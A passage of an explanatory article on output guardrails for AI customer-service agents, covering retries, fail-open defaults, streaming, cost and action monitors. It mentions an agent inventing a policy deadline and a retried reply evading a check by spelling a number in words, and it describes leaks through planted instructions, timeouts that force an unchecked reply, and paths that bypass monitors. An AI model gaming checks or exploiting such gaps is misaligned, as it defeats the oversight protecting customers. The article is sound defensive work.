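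The user doesn't have to click anything. A link can leak data in the same way, but only if the user clicks it. The visible part of the reply may be a good answer. A monitor on the agent's tools won't stop the leak, because the browser sends the data. An output check can stop it, since no data leaves until the reply is on the screen.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported a flaw of this kind to Microsoft. The company used fixed rules to block the technique and certain untrusted links. It prefers such rules where possible because they work even when the model has been tricked. A program can remove every image whose address isn't on an approved list, though nobody has a fixed rule that recognises every planted instruction. The list has to be chosen carefully, because an approved site that lets outsiders read its incoming requests would reopen the leak.

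OWASP also recommends a content security policy, a setting that limits which sites a page can load material from. If the cleaning step misses an image, the browser can still block it from loading.

Developers can overlook the screens that only staff use. In March 2026, Drupal (2026), which makes software for building websites, announced a flaw in its AI module. Editors could ask a model to write part of a page and preview the result in a browser. In some circumstances, the preview could expose secret communications from the request sent to the model. Drupal fixed the flaw in versions 1.1.11 and 1.2.12.

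## What should happen to a reply that fails?

A check only returns a verdict, so the developer has to decide what the user sees when a reply fails. The program can show a fixed message, remove the offending part, ask the agent for a new version, or pass the conversation to a person. It can remove an untrusted image and show the rest of the reply, but if it removes a wrong refund amount, the customer still doesn't know the right one.

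### Four responses to one bad reply

The shop's draft reply correctly reports a refund of £42, but it also gives a made-up 14-day deadline and includes the customer's phone number.

The simplest response is to withhold the draft and show a fixed message, such as "Sorry, we can't answer that here." This needs no extra model call, and the developer can check the wording in advance. It suits replies that should not reach the user in any form, such as the result of a successful jailbreak, because it reveals little to an attacker. But if the guardrail blocks a reply by mistake, an honest user gets no answer. GOV.UK Chat's notice to the tester from Which? listed several possible reasons, so she couldn't tell whether rewording her question would help.

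A fixed message can also mislead. The shop's agent has already issued the refund, so a customer who reads "We can't help with your refund" may ask again, and the agent might pay twice. The program can avoid this by looking up the amount in the refund tool's record and confirming the £42 refund in the message.

Removal works when the program can locate the fault exactly and the rest of the reply makes sense without it. A pattern check can find and delete the phone number. Deleting "within 14 days" would not work, because the customer would then read "you must tell us or you will lose it", which is still false. The program should therefore check the reply again after any cut.

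A rewrite works for faults that the agent can correct with the information it has, but it can't recover the missing half of a table. The program sends back the draft with a reason, for instance that the refund page gives no deadline. Precise reasons help, and in the engineering-design test, error reports let the models correct every invalid result.

A new version may also pass the check without fixing the fault. An agent told that its reply contained a phone number might write the number out in words. The program should request only new text, with the agent's tools switched off, because running the whole agent again could issue a second refund.

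Passing the conversation to a person suits disputes, unclear policies and requests that keep failing. But it is the slowest and most expensive response, and it only works if somebody is on duty.

### Repair in PLLuM's Guard

Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025), in *PLLuM*, describe a family of open Polish language models that six institutions built with funding from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. A program called Guard sits between the user and the model and tests both questions and replies. When it waits for a complete reply, it works like this:

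1. A detector looks for personal data, such as names, addresses and phone numbers, and replaces each item with a placeholder such as "[PERSON]".
2. Guard runs its checks on the whole reply. They include word lists, patterns and three classifiers, for harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression.
3. If any check fails, Guard sends the model a repair prompt, which asks it to revise or remove the offending passage.
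4. Guard checks the new version before showing it to the user.

Guard can also return a preset message instead of attempting a repair. The published description doesn't cover what happens if the repaired reply also fails. An operator would need to limit the number of repairs and then return the preset message, or the user could wait indefinitely.

The first step can damage good replies. If the detector replaced every name, a correct answer to who wrote a novel would become "[PERSON] wrote it". Operators can adjust how much Guard replaces.

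Kocoń and colleagues tested the system on 1,600 items from an independent ethics board, 1,000 disallowed and 600 allowed. Guard was right about 94% of the time. The detailed figures suggest it stopped about 92% of the disallowed items and wrongly stopped about 5% of the allowed ones. These results cover the whole system, including the check on the user's question. They don't include a separate rate for repairs, so they don't show how often a user ends up with a good answer.

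Repair makes most sense when the check is unreliable. Guard's aggression classifier caught only 68% of the aggressive texts in its test, and 36% of the texts it flagged were acceptable. If Guard flags a reply by mistake, the user will probably still get an answer after a repair, though perhaps a blander one, but will get no answer if Guard sends the preset text instead.

### What a retry is worth

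Suppose 2% of an agent's replies are unacceptable, the failures are independent, and the check makes no mistakes. One retry then reduces the share of users without an acceptable reply from 2% to 0.04% (0.02 × 0.02).

But some requests may fail every time, for instance because the shop's website has no page that answers them. If these cause half of the failures, they make up 1% of all requests. The other 99% fail about 1.01% of the time, so after one retry, the ones still failing are 0.99 × 0.0101², or about 0.01% of all requests. Altogether, about 1.01% of requests still have no acceptable reply.

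| Retries | Users without an acceptable reply, per 100,000: independent failures | The same, if half the failures come from requests that always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 40 | 1,010 |
| 2 | about 1 | 1,000 |

The mix of occasional and consistent failures depends on the agent. On the Thinkingbox business tasks, Kimi-K3 rarely failed a task every time, so retries could have helped it a great deal if a check had detected the failures. Retries would have helped GPT-6 Astra less, because there were many more tasks that it failed every time. Developers can estimate the mix for their own product by running a sample of failed requests ten times each.

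Checks miss some bad replies, and each retry gives another bad reply a chance to get through. Suppose a request always produces a bad reply, and the check misses 10% of bad replies, independently each time. The user has a 10% chance of seeing a bad reply if the program doesn't retry, 19% if it allows one retry, and 65% if it allows nine. A program that retries until something passes will eventually show a bad reply to every user who makes such a request.

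The earlier example of 100,000 replies a day, in which the check stopped 1,800 unacceptable replies and 980 acceptable ones, shows the size of this effect. If the check's errors are independent from one draft to the next, a single retry has these results:

| | No retry | One retry, independent failures | One retry, half the failures from requests that always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users still blocked | 2,780 | 77 | 846 |
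| Unacceptable replies shown | 200 | 206 | 292 |

One retry is worthwhile in both cases. It gets an acceptable reply to nearly all the users whose first draft the check wrongly stopped, and to many of those whose first draft was unacceptable. In the last column, though, users also see 92 more bad replies a day.

Retries also reduce the number of people the shop needs to employ. If staff take over every conversation that is still blocked and spend five minutes on each, the work takes about 232 hours a day without retries. One retry cuts this to about 6 hours if failures are independent, or about 71 if half of them come from requests that always fail.

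Retries delay only a few users. If writing and checking a reply takes 10 seconds, one retry adds less than 0.3 seconds to the average wait, but the 2,780 users who need it wait 20 seconds.

### When the check itself breaks

If a check crashes, times out or returns something the program can't read, the program can either fail closed and withhold the reply, or fail open and show it unchecked.

Suppose the shop's agent writes 100,000 replies a day, evenly spread, and 2% are unacceptable. If the LLM judge is down for one hour, about 4,167 replies go unchecked. If the system fails open, users would see about 83 unacceptable replies, compared with about 8 if the judge had been working with a 90% catch rate. If the system fails closed, it would withhold all 4,167 replies, including about 4,083 acceptable ones.

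Failing open may be reasonable for an assistant that suggests recipes, but not for one that answers questions about medicine doses. A developer can also keep a simpler check as a backup. If the judge is down, the shop's pattern for phone numbers still works, and the program can still confirm a refund from the tool's record.

Attackers may be able to exploit a program that fails open. For example, if very long replies make the check time out, an attacker can ask for a very long reply so that it goes through unchecked.

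A developer can end up with this setting without choosing it. OpenAI's Guardrails library adds ready-made checks to a program. According to the library's *Quickstart* in November 2025, the program continued by default if a check failed to run. The broken check returned "false" for the tripwire, the same value as for a reply that had passed, so a program that read only this value would treat both cases the same way.

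OpenAI's example of such a failure is an invalid model name. This disables the check for every reply until somebody notices, whereas a brief outage affects only some replies. The documentation calls the default "Fail-Safe Mode", which is confusing because engineers usually call a system fail-safe if it becomes harmless when it breaks.

In the library's strict mode, a broken check raises an error. The developer's program must then catch the error and show the user a suitable message. Defaults can change between versions, so developers should set the mode explicitly. They can also test the check by regularly sending it a reply it should stop. If the reply passes, the check is either broken or badly designed.

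### Text that is already on the screen

Many chat products stream replies, showing each one while the model is still writing it. This makes the wait feel shorter, but the user may read a bad sentence before the check has finished. The developer can hold the whole reply until it passes, check it in pieces, or show it immediately and withdraw it if it fails.

For example, a model that writes 20 words a second might produce a reply of ten 20-word sentences. Checking the whole reply might take one second, and checking one sentence might take 0.3 seconds.

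| Approach | First words appear after | Last words appear after | Unchecked text on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole reply | 11 seconds | 11 seconds | None |
| Check each sentence | 1.3 seconds | 10.3 seconds | None |
| Show at once, withdraw if it fails | almost no time | 10 seconds | Up to the whole reply |

With the last approach, the verdict arrives after 11 seconds. By then, someone who reads four words a second has read about 44 words. Withdrawing the reply can't undo that, and it also comes too late if the reply contained an image that leaked data when the browser loaded it.

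Some software shows text before checking it unless the developer prevents this. Agno's *Output Guardrail*, a documentation page for another agent-building kit, has a sample check that rejects replies of fewer than 20 characters. The sample streams the reply and runs the check at the end. Agno warns that the text may already have appeared by then, and provides alternative code that waits for the final status before displaying anything. The check is also crude, since "Yes, until Friday." has only 18 characters and may be what the customer needed.

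Checking a reply in pieces lets the user see it sooner but weakens the check. Guard's streaming mode tests each sentence as soon as it is complete, then shows it if it passes. At the first violation, Guard stops the reply and shows a refusal. It can't repair the reply, because the user has already seen the earlier sentences. A customer might read "We have refunded £42 to your card" followed by a refusal, and wonder whether the refund went through.

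A check that tests sentences separately can also miss faults that depend on several of them. "You can return sale items" may be acceptable only if the next sentence adds that they must be faulty. Anthropic's classifier for whole exchanges reduces this problem by evaluating each new batch of text together with the conversation so far. It still can't take into account text the model hasn't written yet. If a policy requires every refund reply to link to the refund page, the classifier can't detect a missing link until the reply ends.

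Checking a reply sentence by sentence can also block more acceptable replies, because each sentence is another chance for error. If a check wrongly stops 1% of acceptable sentences and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10) of acceptable ten-sentence replies.

Some policies can be enforced on a streamed reply with almost no delay. The shop's counter for 16-digit numbers reads one character at a time. If the program holds back each run of digits, including any spaces and hyphens, until the run ends or reaches 16 digits, no forbidden number appears on the screen, and everything else can appear immediately. A developer could stream replies when exact rules of this kind are enough, and hold them when the policy depends on the reply as a whole. The Government Digital Service will face this choice if it goes ahead with its plan for GOV.UK Chat to show the first part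 of each answer early.

### What a blocked user is owed

When a guardrail blocks a reply, the user may be trying to get money back, and rewording the question may only produce the same fixed message. Lawmakers have begun to require that users have a way out of this loop.

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules for automated customer service. Businesses would have to offer the option of talking to a person and provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner" (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). If the chatbot couldn't do what a customer asked, the business would have to transfer them to a person quickly (Gold, 2026, *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*). Failing to tell customers clearly at the start that they aren't dealing with a human would be a deceptive practice (Ashurst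 Perkins Coie, law firm note, *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*). The rules aren't in force yet, and the public can comment on them until December (city announcement in Newsroom America, 2026, *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal*).

The consultant Brinsa (2026) describes the draft in more detail in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*. The city would presume that a business offering no way to reach a person was breaking the rule, though the business could try to prove otherwise. A single step, such as pressing 0, would put the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody was available or the queue was unreasonably long, the business could offer an alternative, such as an email address or a callback within a stated time. Customers would not have a right to speak to someone immediately.

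An assistant that keeps showing the same refusal could well create the kind of loop the draft describes, although the draft doesn't single out output checks. Turning the check off wouldn't solve the problem, because the draft also covers assistants that repeatedly give irrelevant or incorrect answers. Brinsa reports fines of $525 for a first violation and up to $3,500 for repeat offenders, as well as compensation for customers. Under the draft, relying on a technology is no defence, which is close to the tribunal's reasoning in the Air Canada case.

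Companies often judge a support bot by how many conversations never reach an employee. Brinsa points out that a customer who gives up counts as a success on this measure. So does a customer who leaves after an output check has blocked two good replies. The proposal would require businesses to report each year how many conversations the system resolved without a transfer, and how many involved someone who had used it in the previous 72 hours. A shop could calculate the second figure separately for blocked users, which might reveal false blocks that nobody complained about.

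California's AB 1609 goes further for large companies. From 1 January 2027, businesses with revenue above $500 million will have 15 minutes to connect a customer with a person or book a callback, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The fine is up to $5,000 per violation. These businesses will need enough staff for their busiest hour, and a faulty check that suddenly blocks many more replies could put them in breach. PYMNTS also reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This gives Zendesk a reason to avoid unnecessary handovers.

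Reaching a person helps only if that person can solve the problem. For the lost parcel, the employee needs the power to correct a refund, the tool records showing what the agent has already done, and the reason the check stopped the reply. The withheld draft may also be useful, and it may be available, since Agno notes that rejected text can remain in the stored record of a run. The employee's screen should mark the draft as rejected, or the employee might read the invented 14-day deadline to the customer.

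## Is it worth checking every reply?

Blocked users, retries and handovers are all drawbacks of checking, and most of the replies a shop checks were acceptable to begin with. The reason to check them all is that nobody knows in advance which ones are bad. A capable agent can answer the same question well nineteen times and badly the twentieth. Any method that reliably picked out the bad replies would itself have to check every reply.

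### Why a sample is not enough

Checking a random sample is cheaper. Suppose the shop's agent writes 100,000 replies a day, 2% of them unacceptable, and staff read 1,000 chosen at random. They would find about 20 bad ones and could be 95% confident that the true rate was between roughly 1.1% and 2.9%. That is precise enough for many purposes, and the sample doesn't have to grow with the traffic. But even if staff read each sampled reply before the customer did, they would stop only about 20 of the day's 2,000 unacceptable replies.

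Factories face the same choice with parts from suppliers. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains the statistician W. Edwards Deming's argument that, under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none. Inspecting a part costs k₁. Using it uninspected costs p × k₂ on average, where p is the share of parts that are defective and k₂ is the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part. If inspection is cheaper for one part, it is cheaper for all of them, and inspecting a random tenth brings only a tenth of the saving.

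Deming's rule assumes that the factory tests each finished product before it leaves, so a bad part leads to a repair rather than an injured customer. An agent's reply goes straight to the customer, with no later test. The rule also leaves out good parts that an inspector rejects by mistake, and wrongly blocking good replies can be the biggest drawback of an output check.

### The break-even condition

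A check is worth running if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the replies it wrongly withholds plus the cost of the checking itself. For one reply, the condition is

q × c × H > (1 − q) × f × B + K,

where q is the share of replies that are unacceptable, c is the catch rate and f is the false-block rate. H is the average harm when an unacceptable reply reaches a user, compared with what the user would get if the check stopped it. B is the average cost of withholding an acceptable reply, and K is the cost of checking one reply.

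The check in the earlier example has a catch rate of 90% and a false-block rate of 1%. We assume, for illustration, that an unacceptable reply does £50 of harm, a false block costs £1 and a check costs 0.1p. The table shows a day of 100,000 replies at three error rates.

| Unacceptable replies | Rightly stopped | Wrongly stopped | Share of blocks that are correct | Harm prevented | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
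| 2% | 1,800 | 980 | 65% | £90,000 | £1,080 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% | £4,500 | £1,099 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | £450 | £1,100 |

### When the agent improves

As the table shows, an unchanged check prevents less harm as the agent gets better but withholds just as many good replies, which is a serious objection to permanent checking. At an error rate of 0.1%, eleven out of twelve replies it blocks are good. With the prices above, the check stops paying for itself when the error rate falls below about 0.024%, or 24 bad replies a day. If the error rate were low enough, even a free check would do more harm than good, because it would still withhold good replies.

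A check can still be worth running when few of its blocks are correct. At an error rate of 0.1%, it prevents about four times as much harm as it costs, because one bad reply does as much damage as 50 false blocks. A better agent's remaining errors may be harder to catch, but in this example the check would pay for itself as long as it caught more than about 22% of them. If a bad reply did only £5 of harm, though, the shop would lose money on the check at the 0.1% error rate.

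The shop can also try to improve the check. To make 65% of blocks correct again at an error rate of 0.1%, it would have to cut the false-block rate from 1% to about 0.05%. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused only 0.05% of live traffic in total, but they enforced a narrow policy about weapons.

A general-purpose check may have a false-block rate above 1%. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports rates of 4.3% and 3.5% for two small guard models on a set of English tests. Correcting for mislabelled examples lowered the rates to 3.2% and 2.6%. Ordinary customer questions are probably easier to judge than test items, so the rates in a shop could be lower.

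Raising the threshold for a block reduces false blocks, but it can also sharply reduce the catch rate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict. Nearly all of its scores (99.8%) were at zero or one, which left almost none in between for a threshold to separate. With false blocks limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its catch rate. The scores of a guard model that gave a label without reasoning were more evenly spread, so a developer could adjust its threshold gradually.

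To apply the break-even condition, the shop has to know its current error rate, and the number of blocks is a poor guide to it. If the agent improved from 0.1% unacceptable replies to 0.01%, daily blocks would fall only from 1,089 to 1,009. Pal and colleagues at Uber also warn that block rates are not error rates, and that measuring error rates requires labelled examples. Staff can label random samples of blocked and displayed replies to estimate how many blocks are correct and how many bad replies get through.

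### Milliseconds, seconds and cents

Another objection is that checking every reply makes customers wait longer and costs money. The delay and the cost both depend on the kind of check, and published timings range from a fraction of a millisecond to several seconds.

At the fast end, *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed a check that searches prompts for patterns, and *ChannelGuard* (2026) timed a small model that scores text. *StepGuard* (2026) put a guard model on every tool call. The slowest example is *PolicyGuard* (2026), which used a full language model to check an airline agent's actions against the airline's policy.

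| Check | Time for one check |
|---|---|
| Patterns, *Autonomous Topology Mutation* | 0.24 milliseconds |
| Small scoring model, *ChannelGuard* | about 5 milliseconds |
| One-word LLM judge, Pal and colleagues | 19–25 milliseconds (median) |
| Guard model, *StepGuard* | 600 milliseconds |
| Smaller LLM verifier, *PolicyGuard* | 2.6 seconds (median, when the action passes) |
| Full LLM verifier, *PolicyGuard* | 7.9 seconds (median, when the action passes) |

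The tests used different hardware and tasks, so only the large differences are meaningful. GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds to answer in its pilots. Users wouldn't notice another 25 milliseconds, but they would notice another 7.9 seconds.

Uber's judge is fast partly because it writes a single word, while the StepGuard model writes about 195 tokens per check. About 93% of the judge's input is the same each time, so the server can reuse its earlier work on that part. Uber runs the model on its own servers because models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not consistently answer within 100 milliseconds. The tradeoff for this speed is that the server rejects overlong prompts, about 2.1% of production traffic, without judging them. The timings exclude network delays.

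The number of checks matters as much as the speed of each. *AgentBouncer* (2026) used an LLM judge to check a coding agent's requests to the operating system. The judge averaged 7.8 judgements per task, which raised the cost by 38% and the time from 60 to 108 seconds. An older system, AgentSentinel, made 63.7 model calls per task and raised the cost by 364%. An output check usually needs one call per reply.

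Running the check often costs less than having staff review the replies it wrongly blocks. The judge in AgentBouncer cost $0.0036 per task, or about $0.00046 per judgement. At that price, 100,000 checks a day would cost about $46. If the check wrongly stopped 999 replies and staff spent five minutes on each, the shop would pay for about 83 hours of work. Long replies and their sources would cost more to check than a single command, but the shop should probably still worry about false blocks first.

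The computing cost is also falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate is 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold two years later. The slower rate may suit many judges better, because they do work that models could already do two years ago. At that rate, the $46 would fall to about $10 after a year.

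Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay. Earlier estimates of the yearly price drop, cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. The drop applies only to a fixed level of ability, so a shop that keeps moving its judge to the newest model may not save anything. A lower price also doesn't necessarily make the check faster.

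### Cheap checks on everything, costly checks on some

A developer can run a check that takes little compute on every reply, and a second check that takes more compute only on the replies that the first one flags. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are unacceptable. The first check flags 95 of them, along with 5% of the acceptable replies. The second check then stops 95% of the unacceptable replies it receives and 10% of the acceptable ones. Together, the checks stop about 90 unacceptable replies and 500 acceptable ones. This is the same catch rate as before with half the false blocks, and the second check runs on only about 5% of replies.

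The second check can't catch the five bad replies that the first check passed, because it never receives them. The first check should therefore flag even replies that are only slightly suspect, since a mistaken flag usually causes only a short delay.

Another way to save money is to choose by what is at stake. Suppose 10,000 of the shop's daily replies are about refunds. Of these, 1% are unacceptable, and each bad one does £50 of harm. Among the other 90,000, 0.1% are unacceptable, and each does £1 of harm. With the same check and prices as before, the shop gets these results:

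| Replies | Harm prevented | Cost of false blocks and checking | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About refunds | £4,500 | £109 | £4,391 gained |
| About anything else | £81 | £989 | £908 lost |

Here the shop should check every refund reply and leave the rest to cheap exact rules, such as the one against 16-digit numbers. It should still apply Deming's rule, but to each group separately. It also needs to sort the replies carefully, because a program that only looks for the word "refund" would let "you'll get your money back on Friday" skip the costly check.

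### A refund that has already gone out

An output check can't undo what the agent has already done, no matter how fast or accurate the check is. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, withholding its reply may even hide the mistake from the people who could correct it. To prevent such mistakes, the shop needs to check the action itself before the agent takes it.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and gives each proposed action one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. Fixed rules handle the clear cases in a few milliseconds, and a language model can judge the ambiguous ones. If the model is unreachable, the action is held for review. The program also looks for dangerous sequences of harmless-looking steps, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and sending it to a website.

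The program, using its fixed rules, gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios that Yang had written. It scored 96.7% on another 630, but Yang had revised the rules by then and doesn't present this as a test on unseen cases. One wrong verdict in twenty is still too many if the action can't be undone.

The shop can require a person's approval for the riskiest actions. OpenAI's software kit saves the state of a paused run, so the agent can continue from the same point even if an employee approves a refund hours later. Requiring approval only for refunds above a certain amount, such as £50, would keep the queue of requests short.

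OpenAI lets an input guardrail run either before the agent starts or alongside it. Running alongside saves time, but the agent may already have done some work when the guardrail detects a problem. OpenAI therefore recommends finishing the check first when starting the agent early would be too expensive or risky.

A record of what an agent did is useful, but it can't prevent the action. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that the records kept by Google's system for agent payments can help settle a dispute but can't stop an agent from buying something its owner didn't approve.

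Checking an agent's actions doesn't replace checking its replies either. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) describes a defence that examines the agent's tool calls and, in tests, blocked 94.3% of planted instructions that would otherwise have succeeded. The defence can't stop an attack that makes the agent summarise an email incorrectly or put a fraudulent link in its reply, because neither involves a tool call.

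### Which actions does a control actually check?

A monitor can guarantee a limit on refunds only if every refund passes through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) tested how far the controls companies use meet this condition. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. An agent might call a tool over the web, start a program on the same computer, open a network connection directly, or schedule a job to run at midnight.

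They then compared eight arrangements, from no control to a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A common arrangement is a gateway, a program that inspects requests on their way to outside tools. The simplest gateway is certain to check only one of the 15 paths. Five of the paths bypass every control outside the kernel, so adding more gateways doesn't help with those.

To test this analysis, the researchers replayed 15 fixed actions through real agent software, without a language model, so every run was the same. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what the computer did, and the researchers compared its record with each control's own log.

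| Arrangement | Actions checked | Actions that went ahead unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway plus the agent software's own permission system | 7 | 8 |
| Kernel control (ActPlane) | 7 | 8 |

The first arrangement covered all seven tool calls but missed every direct network connection, new process, file change and use of credentials. The kernel control missed all the tool calls and one network message but covered the other seven actions. Together they would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different levels, partly because a kernel control can detect that a program opened a file but not which tool call caused it.

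The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis. The study measures coverage rather than protection, because an action counted as checked even if the control made a bad decision about it.

The gaps matter most for coding agents, which can usually run any command. Removing a path is often easier than monitoring it, and the shop's support agent needs only a few tools, such as order lookup and refunds. If the agent can't run commands or open its own network connections, most of the 15 paths don't exist, and a monitor on the refund tool may be enough.

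### False assurance and blocked warnings

A check can also do harm by making people trust a product too much. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a check that did nothing. The researchers sent material to two text-only guard models as images. The test software removed each image before calling the guard, so the models blocked none of 100 harmful inputs and none of 200 harmless ones. When the same guards received text, their block rates were 87 and 80 percentage points higher for harmful inputs than for ordinary harmless ones.

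A manager who saw zero blocks might conclude that nobody had sent anything harmful. The shop could have the same problem if its agent attached images to replies and the output check read only the text. To find such gaps, developers need to test the check with good and bad examples in every form the product can produce.

Blocking more replies doesn't always make an agent safer. Amer and colleagues argue that a cautious check may withhold a warning, a remedy, or information that would show the policy to be wrong. For example, a check for "no medical advice" could block a reply that tells someone to call an ambulance. Pal and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when their judge blocked 92.2% of messages that combined something legitimate with something forbidden. Counting those mixed messages as ones the judge should have passed would raise its false-block rate from 3.6% to 17.1%.

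This objection changes the break-even calculation. Suppose one in 1,000 wrongly withheld replies contained an urgent warning, and withholding it did £10,000 of harm. The average cost of a false block would rise from £1 to £11. If 0.1% of replies were unacceptable, false blocks would cost about £11,000 a day, while the check would prevent only £4,500 of harm. The shop could reduce the danger by putting emergency contacts in its fixed message and passing urgent conversations to a person.

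Amer and colleagues argue on ethical grounds that guardrails can give false assurance, but they don't measure whether companies with guardrails become careless. They object more to how a company describes and supervises its check than to running one. They ask companies to state exactly what the check assures, estimate the possible downsides of its restrictions, and name people who can question the results and change the policy. Those people need information, authority and enough time, since an employee who must approve a refund every ten seconds has little chance to judge any of them.

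In the shop's case, some of this supervision would take very little time. If the agent's error rate were 0.1% and an employee read 50 blocked replies, about 46 would be acceptable. The employee would see on the first morning that the check was mostly blocking acceptable replies, and could start to find out why.
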